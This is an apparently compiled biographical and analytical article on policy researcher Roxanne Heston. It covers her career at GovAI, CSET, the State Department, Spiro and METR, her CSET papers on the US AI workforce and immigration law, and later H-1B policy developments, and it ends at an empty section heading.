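# Roxanne Heston: Career and Research on AI Talent, Immigration and Corporate AI Labs

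## Education, research posts and government work

Roxanne Heston, who also goes by Rox, is an American policy researcher. She worked as a research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington, and then as an artificial intelligence (AI) policy adviser at the US Department of State. While at CSET she co-wrote three papers, published in 2019 and 2020, on the American AI workforce, immigration law and the AI laboratories that US technology companies run around the world. She has since co-founded a tuberculosis charity and joined the policy staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

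Most public information about Heston's career comes from short biographies on the websites of organisations she has worked with. These give the rough order of her posts but not when she earned her degrees, started at CSET, left the State Department or joined METR. Publications, acknowledgments and one photograph caption help narrow down some of these dates.

### Tulane and early research assistance

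Heston earned a Bachelor of Science in economics with honours from Tulane University in New Orleans, which she attended on a full scholarship. According to CSET, she was also an Altman Scholar in International Studies & Business there and a member of Omicron Delta Kappa, an American honour society for student leaders.

Before joining CSET, she assisted Richard Danzig, Ben Buchanan and a group at Oxford University with their research. Danzig is a former US Secretary of the Navy who later advised the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. In June 2018 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, launched his report *Technology Roulette*, on the danger that militaries will lose control of the technologies they compete to acquire. The launch was close to the period when Heston was doing this research work, but her biographies do not name the publications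 she worked on for Danzig, and the dates alone do not show that she contributed to this one.

The same is true of Buchanan, a cybersecurity scholar with a doctorate in war studies from King's College London. He also became a colleague, and his biography appears with those of other early CSET staff in *Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Georgetown University*, an entry in LittleSis, a database of institutional ties.

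### The Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford

The Oxford group was the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which was then a team within the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Heston's biographies mention GovAI but not FHI.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, to study large questions about the future of humanity with researchers from philosophy, mathematics, computer science and economics. Sandberg (2024), a long-serving member of staff, tells its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. In its early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and it worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. Over time it worked more on catastrophic risks. AI became central to its work after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book,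 *Superintelligence* (2014).

Most of that early AI work dealt with technical safety and forecasting. Sandberg recalls a growing sense that a technical solution might not be enough, because someone would still have to develop and deploy the safe systems, which posed its own problems. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, joined in 2017 to build a team to work on those problems. At the end of that year, the Future of Humanity Institute (2018) announced a Governance of AI Program co-directed by Bostrom and Dafoe. It would follow the uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but focus mainly on advanced systems that did not yet exist.

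*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) set out a research agenda for the new field. Dafoe distinguished AI safety, which deals with how people build AI, from AI governance, which deals with the institutions and circumstances in which they build and use it. He divided the research into three parts: the technical landscape (what AI can do, how fast it is improving and what goes into it), the politics of AI among firms, governments and publics, and the "ideal governance" that people would choose if they could design it freely. The agenda concentrates on extreme risks, including great-power war and AI systems whose aims conflict with human values, but Dafoe cautioned that he was not claiming such outcomes were likely.

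The group grew quickly. Dafoe reported in *GovAI Annual Report 2018* that by the end of the year it had five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates in Europe and the United States, and had produced more than ten research outputs that year. It had also taken the name Center for the Governance of AI to signal its growth, and Dafoe described it as "housed at the Future of Humanity Institute". Talent, later Heston's main subject at CSET, was already part of the group's work. In his 2018 report on China's AI strategy, Jeffrey Ding listed talented scientists, hardware and data among the drivers of AI development.

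GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent organisation. The Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and then declined to renew its remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy for both GovAI's departure and FHI's closure. He warns that his history is not unbiased, so his explanation is best read as one side of a dispute.

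Two documents link Heston to the group. A photograph in Sandberg's history, with a caption about the programme's launch in 2017, shows her in a row of nine people with Bostrom, Dafoe, Ben Garfinkel and Jade Leung. The caption does not give her role. In the first footnote of his agenda, Dafoe thanks "Rox Heston" and some forty others, including Danzig, for comments, conversations and related work. He says that he wrote most of the text himself and notes where others supplied substantial parts, so the footnote shows little more than that she took part in the discussion. His annual report for 2018 lists no publication of hers. This fits the modest wording of her own biographies, in which she "assisted" research.

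### CSET and the three papers

CSET began in January 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant to Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy, the American funder that recommended the grant, described it as a think tank for policy analysis where national and international security meet emerging technologies. CSET's first head was Jason Matheny, a former director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence community's research agency. Its first research programme focused on AI and advanced computing.

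CSET, part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, now describes its purpose as giving decision-makers "data-driven analysis" of the security implications of new technologies. Its hiring matched that description, with Dewey Murdick joining as founding director of data science. By January 2022 CSET listed him as director of the whole organisation. A young analyst there had access to specialists whom a small policy institute would rarely have. The acknowledgments of Heston's 2020 paper thank Murdick for comments and two other people for help with data and graphics.

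The ties between CSET and the Oxford group were close. Open Philanthropy was also a major funder of FHI, awarding it £13.3 million in 2018. Helen Toner worked for Open Philanthropy, studied the Chinese AI industry from Beijing as a GovAI research affiliate, and then joined CSET, where she is now executive director, according to CSET's *Helen Toner*. Remco Zwetsloot, Heston's most frequent co-author, had compiled a GovAI syllabus on AI and international security. In 2018 he, Toner and Ding published an article in *Foreign Affairs* on the dangers of treating AI as a zero-sum contest between the United States and China. The footnote that thanks Heston also names Toner and Zwetsloot. Heston was thus one of several people who moved from the Oxford circle to CSET, though no source explains how CSET came to hire her.

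Heston was a research analyst at CSET. For part of her time there, she was also a master's student in Georgetown's Security Studies Program, according to *Roxanne Heston*, an earlier biography hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy organisation. FAS does not explain why it hosts the biography, which is not evidence that she worked there. She completed the degree, according to CSET's later biography.

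CSET lists three papers under her name. *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (2019) examines the supply of people with AI skills. It is by Zwetsloot, with Heston and Zachary Arnold as contributing authors. *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector* (2019) examines how immigration law affects that supply. Its authors are, in order, Arnold, Heston, Zwetsloot and Tina Huang. Arnold and Huang were also Heston's colleagues at CSET.

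Heston is first author only on the third paper, *Mapping U.S. Multinationals' Global AI R&D Activity* (Heston and Zwetsloot, 2020), which traces where six large American technology companies keep their AI laboratories and staff. None of the three papers lists who wrote which passage, so author order is the only public indication of her share, and an imprecise one because conventions on it vary. Still, she moved from contributor to first author in little more than a year.

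### The State Department

Heston had moved into government by the time the third paper appeared in December 2020. According to its acknowledgments, she co-wrote it as a research analyst at CSET and was now "detailed as an artificial intelligence policy adviser" in the State Department's Office of the Science and Technology Adviser. A detail is a temporary assignment of someone from another organisation to a government office.

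According to the acknowledgments, she finished her part of the paper before joining the department, and the views in it are not necessarily those of the US government. The paper is therefore neither a State Department product nor a guide to the advice she gave there. The paper's staff counts date from May 2020, so she probably joined the department in the second half of that year, although Zwetsloot, the contact for questions about the paper, could have updated the figures without her.

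CSET's biography gives her title at the department as "Department of State CSET Fellow". This is the only fellowship in her record; at CSET she was an analyst throughout. The title and the word "detailed" both suggest that CSET lent her to the department, but neither organisation has published the terms. The biography now describes the fellowship in the past tense.

The office she joined brings scientific and technical knowledge into the State Department, and its head advises the secretary of state. McKenzie (2024), in *New Chief S&T Adviser at State Department Looks to Expand Cadre*, reported that the adviser Patricia Gruber wanted to build up the department's expertise in science and technology and strengthen American science diplomacy, the use of scientific cooperation in foreign relations. Gruber, a maritime technologist, began her three-year term in September 2023, almost three years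 after the first record of Heston in the office, and priorities may have shifted in between. Heston's job title shows that she advised on AI policy, but the biographies don't mention any negotiation, document or decision she worked on.

### Spiro and METR

In November 2023, Heston and Habiba Banu started Spiro, a charity that screens for tuberculosis and works to prevent it, with a focus on children. They announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and careers. They were seeking $198,000 for the first year to cover the founders' time, visits to countries where Spiro might operate, and a pilot. They had been promised between a fifth and a half of that amount.

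Tuberculosis spreads easily within a home, so Spiro's programmes find people who live with a known patient and help them get screened. The programmes then help those with active disease get treatment and offer the others preventive medicine. *Spiro*, a profile by the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, places the work in Pakistan and lists Heston and Banu as co-founders. The Stop TB Partnership's *Partners' Directory* lists both as co-directors, with Banu as the main contact.

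The charity has grown since. According to a note dated 29 August in Banu's 2026 post, *Spiro an update 2.5 years on and a fundraising ask*, Spiro had met a $512,000 fundraising goal and was preparing to expand in Sindh, a province of Pakistan, from October.

Heston has meanwhile returned to AI. METR's *Rox Heston* lists her as a member of its policy staff who works on strategy with Beth Barnes, its founder and chief executive. METR designs and runs evaluations of generative AI models. Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before METR, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. Heston's entry describes her experience as US policy on AI and other emerging technologies, security and international partnerships. It also credits her with founding Spiro and a Network on Emerging Threats in Washington, but gives no further detail about the network. METR must have written the entry after Spiro, a charity,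 began.

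## The 2019 report on the US AI workforce

In Heston's first CSET paper, *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (2019), Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold reviewed the evidence on AI talent for policymakers. They argued that the United States had too few people with AI skills and relied on people from abroad to fill the gap, while other countries were competing harder for the same people. They proposed immigration reform as the short-term remedy and education and research programmes as the long-term one. Most of their figures come from existing job-site data, company reports and government surveys, so the argument depends on how well those sources capture AI talent.

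### Evidence of a shortage

The report begins with data from job advertisements. On the job site Monster, listings for many AI skills rose more than fivefold between 2015 and 2017, and demand for skills in deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, rose more than thirtyfold. On Indeed, AI postings more than doubled between 2015 and 2018, while job searches grew only slowly. AI postings on Glassdoor doubled in 11 months, and the company's chief economist expected demand to exceed supply for at least another five years.

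Pay was also high. US respondents to a survey by Kaggle, a website for data scientists, reported a median salary of $110,000, and top people in corporate labs earned several times that. In a 2018 World Economic Forum survey, firms ranked skill gaps among their two biggest barriers to adopting new technology.

This evidence is uneven. The Monster figures are growth rates without starting numbers, and a thirtyfold rise is easier to reach from a small base. The Kaggle figure covers a single year's pay, so it cannot show that pay was rising. The World Economic Forum asked firms about skills in general, though most of them also wanted to invest in AI.

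In an endnote, the authors acknowledged that experts disagree about whether there is a general shortage of scientists and engineers, but said they knew of no expert who doubted the shortage in AI. They cited a Bloomberg article, which also appeared as IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018). The article describes intense competition for AI staff. It also points out that Element AI, a Montreal startup that had published a widely quoted estimate of the talent pool, had a reason to make talent look scarce, because customers who doubt they can hire their own experts are more likely to buy its services. Element AI's chief executive replied that the shortage was real and was slowing his own company's growth.

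### How many AI workers are there?

Measuring a shortage requires knowing roughly how many people are available. Estimates published in 2017 and 2018 of the size of the world's AI talent pool differed by a factor of more than thirty, even excluding the lowest estimate.

| Estimate | Published by | People counted |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10,000 | Element AI, 2017 | People active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years |
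| About 22,000 | Element AI, February 2018 | PhD holders with AI and coding skills, within a limit on the date of the PhD |
| At most 90,000 | Element AI, February 2018 | The same group without the date limit |
| 200,000 to 300,000 | Tencent, December 2017 | AI researchers and industry practitioners |
| 720,325 | Diffbot, December 2018 | People with machine learning skills, with or without a PhD |

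Element AI searched LinkedIn for PhD holders whose profiles mentioned concepts such as deep learning and tools such as the programming language Python. According to IndustryWeek, they had to have earned the PhD since 2015, but according to BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration*, they had to have earned it by 2015, so that they had had time to gain work experience. Removing this filter roughly quadrupled the count.

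Diffbot, a Silicon Valley company, used software that read CVs, staff biographies, university directories, research papers and other web pages in several languages, according to Xconomy's *Diffbot's A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise*. Although machine learning is only one part of AI, Diffbot found far more people because it looked beyond LinkedIn and did not require a PhD. It also had a commercial interest in the count, which advertised its database. Zwetsloot and colleagues thought that Diffbot and Tencent both included people with only basic machine learning skills, or even just software skills.

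Neither LinkedIn nor Diffbot covered China well, and the authors concluded that no credible estimate of China's AI workforce existed. The LinkedIn counts were also unstable. VentureBeat (2019) reported that Element AI's figure had risen from 22,000 to more than 36,000 in a year. New PhDs alone are unlikely to explain this increase, and some people may have added AI to their profiles.

The authors decided that no single number was correct, because the relevant skills depend on the kind of AI work. A company may need a researcher to lead a team, a programmer to write code, or specialists in data and hardware. The authors occasionally used statistics on graduate students in computer science and computer engineering instead. Surveys suggested that people with graduate degrees in these fields still filled most of the important roles on AI teams, and the data on this group were more reliable.

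CSET's later estimates for the United States vary even more. *U.S. AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Koslosky and colleagues, 2021) put the AI workforce at 14 million people in 2019, or 9 percent of all workers. It counted everyone in occupations that could help to develop or sell an AI product, including legal compliance officers and purchasing agents. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) counted only people who help to build AI systems, about 519,000. Under the older CSET definition, the figure would have been nearly 28 million.

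Rathinam and Kinoshita trained a program to recognise AI development jobs from the duties in job advertisements. They then multiplied the share of such advertisements in each occupation by the number of people working in it. This assumes that an occupation's current workers resemble the people employers are advertising for, which nobody has tested directly for AI jobs.

### Foreign-born workers and students

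Among computer scientists working in the United States, 51 percent of those with master's degrees and 59 percent of those with PhDs were foreign-born. For engineers, the shares were 35 and 55 percent. In 2017, foreign students without permanent residence made up around 70 percent of master's students and 62 percent of PhD students in computing fields.

Zwetsloot and colleagues concluded from such figures that most of the US AI workforce was foreign-born. That is plausible for researchers with PhDs, but the data don't support it for the workforce as a whole. The national figures leave out workers without a graduate degree and cover all of computing and engineering, not just AI. Zwetsloot and colleagues also cited a figure of about 65 percent for Silicon Valley, which covers all computer and mathematics professionals in one unusual region.

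Being foreign-born is also different from being a foreign citizen. About half of the foreign-born university teaching and research staff in computing and engineering had become US citizens. In *A magnet for overseas talent, US might lose AI race*, a *South China Morning Post* article about the paper, Hu blurred this distinction by reporting that 65 percent of Silicon Valley's computer and mathematics professionals "are not US nationals".

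According to the report, foreign graduates also want to stay in the United States. The usual measure is the stay rate, the share still in the country a given number of years after graduating. The report's summary gives a rate of around 80 percent for PhD graduates in AI-related fields. In the more detailed figures, about 75 percent of computer science and engineering PhD graduates who had studied on temporary visas stayed for at least ten years. The rate was around 85 percent for students from India and China but only 60 to 70 percent for those from allied countries. Five-year and ten-year rates were similar, which suggests that most who leave do so early.

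These rates describe people who graduated in 2005 and 2010 and were still in the country in 2015. They show how attractive the United States was before the policy changes that worried the authors, but not whether those changes were driving people away.

The report also argued that foreign workers were not taking jobs from Americans. It cited interviews in which executives said demand was so great that they would hire both a qualified American and a qualified foreigner. This is weak evidence, because employers benefit from a larger pool of applicants.

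### Foreign competition and too few teachers

About 20 other countries had adopted national AI strategies in two years, and several had set up special visas to recruit technology workers or entrepreneurs. In 2017, 62 percent of fast-growing Canadian companies said that applications from people in the United States had risen noticeably. Between 2016 and 2018, the share of US colleges reporting that admitted students had chosen to stay in their home countries rose from 14 to 39 percent, and the share reporting that they had lost students to a third country rose from 19 to 59 percent.

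Enrolment figures were less alarming. The number of foreign students in US graduate engineering programmes fell by 10 percent in each of two successive years, but in computer science, the report's proxy for AI, it rose by 2 percent and then 6 percent. The United States also had eight of the world's top 15 AI universities in 2018, down from nine in 2014, although China had gone from one to four.

According to the report, a lack of teachers could hold back growth at home and send good foreign students elsewhere. The number of bachelor's degrees in computer science and computer engineering nearly tripled between 2009 and 2017, but the number of computer science PhD students hardly changed between 2007 and 2017. Applications to one doctoral programme at Berkeley grew from 341 in 2008 to more than 2,500 in 2017, while its yearly intake grew from 10 to 38. Many people in the field blamed companies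 for hiring professors away with high salaries, large datasets and computing power. Companies had little reason to train people, since competitors could hire newly trained workers away.

A later study, CSET's *AI Faculty Shortages*, confirmed much of the mismatch but questioned this explanation. Between 2011 and 2020, enrolment in the computer science departments it examined rose from 60,661 to 182,262, while their teaching and research staff grew by only 43 percent. Students per staff member roughly doubled, from 14 to 29. Some professors left for industry, but the number of new PhD graduates entering academia each year stayed about the same. The main problem seemed to be that universities had not created enough posts.

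### Proposals and open questions

The first proposals concerned immigration, which the authors soon covered at length in a separate paper. In the 2019 report, they asked agencies to find out which parts of the immigration system caused AI workers the most trouble, and urged the government to halt changes that would make the country less attractive. To protect American technology, they favored investment screening, better information security and prosecutions for espionage over visa restrictions on whole nationalities.

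The report suggested giving universities access to government data and financial help with computing power. It recommended that Congress help schools teach computer science earlier, train more teachers and reach groups with little access to the subject. Companies would be able to deduct spending on AI training from their taxes, as they could for equipment. This would make training cheaper, but a competitor could still hire the trained worker. Federal agencies would list the AI applications they wanted and the skills they lacked, and the government's personnel office would count its AI experts and vacancies.

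The proposals did not include more university teaching posts, the remedy that CSET's later study points to. Those posts appear only in the research agenda, where the authors asked how many more students universities could train with more money for hiring staff. They also asked which visas AI workers used, where companies did their AI research, and whether more talent at home would slow the movement of laboratories abroad. They wanted to know, too, how much AI knowledge foreign governments were acquiring and whether AI researchers would consider working for the US government. Heston's two later papers take up the questions about visas and company research.

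### Later evidence on the shortage

Rising job postings and high pay show that employers want more people, but they do not prove a lasting shortage. High pay draws newcomers into a field, and the shortage ends once enough of them have qualified. This can take much longer for researchers with PhDs than for programmers.

A 2021 CSET study of the labour market found that employment and pay for computer and information research scientists had grown so strongly between 2015 and 2019 that demand probably exceeded supply. But training seemed to be keeping up with demand for software developers and data scientists, and the study found no sign of a notable gap for project managers or user experience designers.

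Gehlhaus and colleagues declined to claim a general shortage of AI talent. They interviewed ten companies, too few to represent all employers. The companies found top PhD-level staff much harder to recruit than other technical workers. They had difficulty hiring software developers only when they wanted "exceptional" ones.

More recent figures also show AI specialists and ordinary software workers faring differently. Rathinam and Kinoshita found 331,445 US advertisements for AI development jobs in 2025, about 0.8 percent of all postings, compared with an average of 0.3 percent since 2010. Indeed Hiring Lab found that postings for all software development jobs rose almost 15 percent between February 2025 and mid-2026 but were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase in the year to May 2026 and jobs with AI in the title for 37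 percent, with some jobs counted in both groups.

Actual hiring looks even weaker. Rachitsky (2026) reported in *State of the tech job market* that US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000.

One of the 2019 indicators still points to a shortage. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2026), Indeed had fewer searches than postings for AI jobs in early 2026, even though unemployed people outnumbered vacancies in the economy as a whole.

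Pay is harder to reconcile with a shortage. WageDex, which republishes official statistics, shows median pay for computer and information research scientists rising by 14.2 percent between May 2019 and May 2025, compared with 24.5 percent for the median occupation. If these researchers had become steadily scarcer, their pay should have risen faster than other people's. But the category includes computer researchers who do not work on AI, and the median is little affected by pay at the very top. In China, employers were still paying heavily for elite AI specialists, who can earn 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

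## The 2019 report on immigration law and AI workers

In Heston's second CSET paper, *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector*, Arnold, Heston and colleagues (2019) traced the legal routes by which foreign AI workers get permission to work in the United States, estimated how many used each one and proposed reforms. They used government data and background discussions with people in AI and immigration, and called the result a preliminary assessment. According to CSET's summary, most of the problems they found were years or decades old, but recent policy changes had made them worse.

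### From student visa to green card

Most foreign AI workers first come as students, visiting scholars or temporary workers. Students usually arrive on F-1 visas. The government does not limit the number of these visas, and holders can stay until they finish their studies, including any further degrees. Applicants have to show that they do not intend to remain after graduating, although most PhD graduates in AI-related fields stay.

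The next step is Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets graduates work for one year, or up to three if they studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). OPT has no cap and places fewer requirements on employers than other routes do. Approvals grew from about 80,000 in 2008 to more than 276,000 in 2017.

To stay longer, most graduates need an employer to sponsor them for H-1B status, the main temporary status for skilled workers. The law allows 85,000 new H-1B workers a year and reserves 20,000 of those places for people with a master's degree or higher from a US university. Universities and some other employers, mostly non-profits, are exempt from the cap. Other employers applied for far more places than existed, so US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) ran a yearly lottery.

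One large technology employer reported that it typically won places for 50 to 60 percent of its entries, even though most of its employees qualified for the master's allocation. Arnold and colleagues do not name the employer, but they took the figure from the same court declaration as their figures on the chipmaker Intel.

If a STEM graduate enters three yearly draws, each with an independent 50 to 60 percent chance, the chance of winning at least once is about 88 to 94 percent (1 − 0.5³ to 1 − 0.4³). This calculation is not in the report. Real graduates may do worse, because the odds change from year to year, people without an American master's degree have a smaller chance, and the employer has to be willing to keep applying. A graduate with only one year of OPT might get a single try.

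OPT therefore keeps many people in the country between lotteries. In late 2018, Intel was using it to retain more than a thousand employees who had not been selected in that year's lottery. The company estimated that without OPT it could hire only 30 percent of the highly skilled graduates it was hiring. These figures come from a lawsuit over whether OPT was legal, and Intel had an interest in showing how much it needed the programme. Graduates who run out of OPT have to leave unless they take another degree, find an employer exempt from the lottery or get a narrower type of visa.

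H-1B status lasts three years, and an employer can extend it once. People waiting for a green card, which gives permanent residence, can then get one-year extensions. Both H-1B status and an employer's green card application are tied to a particular job, so workers who change jobs can lose their status or their place in the queue. This also makes it harder for startups to recruit. In a working paper cited in the report, Michael Roach and John Skrentny found that foreign PhDs who needed a visa were as likely as American PhDs to apply for startup jobs and receive offers, but 56 percent less likely to work at a startup.

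The government can issue only about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for spouses and children. In 2017, family members received 54 percent of the cards in the three categories that matter most for skilled workers. People from any one country can receive at most 7 percent of all employment-based and family-based green cards, about 25,600 a year.

The country limit makes nationality more important than skill. A European could apply immediately, though the process might take many months or years. Most Chinese applicants would probably wait several years. An Indian with a recent Stanford PhD in machine learning and a good job at Microsoft could expect to wait decades. In April 2018, 306,601 Indian applicants and 67,031 Chinese applicants were in the queue, not counting their families. Each year of delay leads more applicants to give up and leave.

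### How many AI workers use each route

Three other temporary routes serve narrower groups. The J-1 is for visiting academics, interns and trainees. Holders generally have to go home for two years before applying for another status such as the H-1B, though the government often waives this rule. The L-1 lets a multinational company transfer managers and specialists to the United States if they have worked for it abroad for at least a year. The O-1 is for people of "extraordinary ability", which they must document with major awards, patents, many publications or similar evidence. Most organisations avoid the O-1 because its criteria are demanding.

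| Route | New entrants a year | In technical fields | With significant AI skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 275,000 | 145,000 | 10,000 to 15,000 |
| H-1B | 108,000 | 80,000 | Several thousand |
| J-1 | 300,000 | 50,000 to 75,000 | A few thousand |
| L-1 | 30,000 to 50,000 | 10,000 to 15,000 | About a thousand |
| O-1 | 10,000 to 15,000 | One or two thousand | A few hundred |
| Employment-based green card | 64,000 | 30,000 to 35,000 | A few thousand |

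The figures in this table from Arnold and colleagues become less reliable from left to right. Most of the first column comes from government statistics. They calculated the green card figure as 46 percent of the yearly cap, assuming that family members take the rest. For OPT, they estimated the number in technical fields from 2017 totals and the average STEM share between 2008 and 2016, which was 53 percent.

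The last column is based partly on a July 2019 poll in which CSET asked experts how common AI skills were among technology workers. The report does not give the number of experts or the spread of their answers. Adding up the column would also count some people more than once, because someone who moves from OPT to an H-1B and then to a green card enters three routes in different years. The table does support a rough ranking, with OPT bringing in more AI workers than any other route.

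### The proposed reforms

The first group of proposals would create new routes. Congress could exempt AI researchers, technologists, entrepreneurs and graduates of top American AI programmes from the caps on H-1Bs and green cards. It could also create separate visas for emerging technologies, raise or abolish the caps for everyone, or at least link them to population, economic growth or the labour market. The report noted that fashion models, athletes, Chilean citizens and some ministers of religion already had special treatment. It also proposed abolishing the 7 percent limit for each country. On its own, that would move Indian applicants forward in the green card queue and others back, because the total number of green cards would stay the same.

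An exemption for AI workers would need a legal definition of an AI worker. The authors acknowledged in an endnote that no common definition existed, and employers would have a reason to describe ordinary software jobs as AI jobs. Raising the caps for everyone avoids the need for a definition but is a much larger political request.

The executive branch could make some changes without Congress. Heston and her coauthors asked USCIS to interpret "extraordinary ability" to better fit AI specialists. They also asked the secretary of homeland security to let AI workers apply for green cards without an employer's sponsorship, though they admitted that the second change would achieve little while the caps remained.

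Some politicians preferred to give skilled workers the places that then went to relatives, refugees and winners of the diversity lottery, a separate draw for people from countries that send few immigrants. The authors thought this would not be enough because the existing quotas were too low. They added that many of the immigrants admitted in these other ways are also skilled. In 2015, about 47 percent of those who received green cards through family or the diversity lottery had been to college, compared with 29 percent of native-born citizens.

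The second group of proposals dealt with rules and paperwork. In 2015, the government refused 6 percent of employment-based visa claims, and by 2019 it was on course to refuse nearly a third, according to an analysis reported in Axios' *Immigration policy could handicap the U.S. in the AI talent race* (2019). In October 2017, USCIS had told its officers to stop deferring to earlier approvals, even for a routine extension of the same job. Arnold and colleagues wanted it to reverse that instruction. They also asked the administration to:

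- keep OPT and defend it in court
- carry out a 2016 rule that would let many foreign startup founders stay and work
- drop plans to put a time limit on student status
- let the spouses of H-1B workers waiting for green cards keep their right to work
- end compulsory interviews for lower-risk applicants

To show how slow the American system was, the report noted that Canada processed many skilled work permits in two weeks or less, while an H-1B could take six months or more. An endnote explained that the gap was sometimes smaller because USCIS offered 15-day processing for $1,410, although the agency had repeatedly suspended this service.

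The third group concerned security checks on foreign students and workers. The report called on Congress and the executive branch to review these checks and narrow those that covered whole nationalities. It also recommended deadlines and more scientifically trained staff for the security reviews that several agencies carry out on some visa applicants.

Much of the evidence that these obstacles were driving AI talent away came from surveys and anecdotes. The authors acknowledged that the data did not yet show a fall in enrolment or stay rates among PhD students in AI fields. Another endnote cites a study of the 2004 cut in the H-1B cap. The cut significantly reduced H-1B hiring overall, but the study found no apparent effect on computer-related occupations as a whole. This finding complicates the report's claim that the caps do the most damage, and it belonged in the main text.

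### Outsourcing and technology transfer

Critics of the H-1B programme say it serves outsourcing companies and undercuts American workers. Staffing firms that pay relatively little have long been its largest users, and some large companies have replaced entire IT departments with H-1B workers. Arnold and colleagues replied that these firms were a small subset of employers. Companies with active AI programmes hired more than 34,000 H-1B workers between 2015 and 2018. On average, these companies offered higher wages than other types of employers and sponsored more of their H-1B workers for green cards, which suggested they were filling long-term jobs.

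This reply shows that AI companies use the programme differently from staffing firms. It does not settle whether they pay foreigners less than Americans, because it compares types of employer rather than workers in the same job. The 34,000 also includes everyone these companies hired on an H-1B, whatever their work. The report noted that narrowing the definition of H-1B jobs to exclude routine IT work could help AI employers at the expense of staffing firms, depending on the wording.

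The other objection is that open routes help rivals, especially China, acquire American technology. The authors agreed that illicit transfer was a serious threat and that foreign nationals were sometimes responsible. But they considered immigration policy "too blunt an instrument" against it and, like the workforce paper, preferred tools outside the immigration system. They quoted a senior intelligence veteran who argued that few scholars arrive intending to steal technology, so border checks cannot predict who will. Based on the number of legal and regulatory cases, the veteran thought it unlikely that even 1 percent of the 360,000 Chinese students and scholars in the country were involved in theft.

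Such cases include only detected theft, and 1 percent of 360,000 is still 3,600 people. The argument about prediction is stronger because it holds whatever the true number is. The report also acknowledged that many security measures are secret, so public sources could not establish that the measures were ineffective overall.

### US policy in 2025 and 2026

Recent policy has mostly moved away from these proposals. In September 2025, the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on employers bringing new H-1B workers from overseas. In June 2026, a federal judge ruled in favour of 20 states that had challenged the fee (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*), finding that it was an illegal tax (Accounting Today, *Trump H-1B charge tests bounds of fee-setting authority*, 2026). A court in Washington had reached a conflicting decision (HNGN, *Judge Voids Trump's $100K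 H-1B Fee as Unlawful Tax*, 2026). An appeals court later refused to suspend the June ruling while the government appealed (Law360, *1st Circ. Won't Stay Decision Blocking $100K H-1B Visa Fee*).

Trump nevertheless extended the fee until 21 September 2027. The administration said it aimed to curb misuse of the programme and protect American jobs and wages, Sen (2026) reported in *Trump renews $100,000 H-1B fee for another year, targets layoffs*. The fee was still blocked in mid-October, according to a Congressional Research Service assessment described in Prokerala's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026).

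A second fee could affect foreign graduates of American universities more directly. In August 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed charging $103,265 for every H-1B petition under the cap, including those for people with American master's degrees. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) presents the charge as a way to recover the costs of running the legal immigration system. The 2025 fee applied to workers hired abroad, but this one would also cover graduates moving from OPT to jobs with private companies. Startups would find it especially hard to pay, while universities and other exempt employers would not have to pay it.

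In February 2026, the administration replaced the random H-1B lottery with a weighted selection that favours higher-paid and more highly skilled applicants. In the 2019 report, Arnold and colleagues had expected a similar preference for higher-paying jobs to help the AI sector indirectly, because AI employers generally pay more, though they would rather have raised the caps. The new system may still hurt recent graduates in junior jobs. It also means that past lottery odds no longer apply to new applicants.

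In March 2026, the Department of Labor proposed raising the minimum wages for foreign professionals. For entry-level jobs, the minimum would rise from about the 17th percentile of comparable local wages to the 34th. DHS lists a related rule whose title covers both temporary and permanent employment, so the change would apparently apply to green card sponsorship as well as H-1Bs. It would not shorten the waits for employment-based green cards, which IFP's *High-Skilled Immigration* describes as growing.

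Two administrative disputes from 2019 have also returned. The government has proposed that officers again stop deferring to earlier approvals when an employer seeks an extension, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Deshbandhu (2026). It has also finalized a rule ending the automatic renewal of work permits for some foreigners, including spouses of H-1B workers. The rule is milder than the plan the authors opposed, which would have ended spouses' right to work, but a slow renewal could still interrupt someone's job.

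Other measures target the outsourcing problem. Since September 2026, companies with at least 50 US workers, more than half of them on H-1B or L-1 status, have had to pay an extra $4,000 for each H-1B extension and $4,500 for each L-1 extension, according to *New US Rule Raises H-1B Extension Costs for Visa-Dependent Firms* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. The administration has also ordered agencies to scrutinise H-1B employers that have laid off American workers, according to Law360's *Employers See Moving Targets With H-1B Fee, And New Limits*. Unlike the extra charge, the $103,265 fee would also apply to companies that rely less on temporary foreign workers.

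The Congressional Research Service also noted a steep decline in H-1B applications from major technology companies. The higher costs may explain part of the decline, but US companies have also been hiring far fewer software engineers than in 2022.

### Who cites the report

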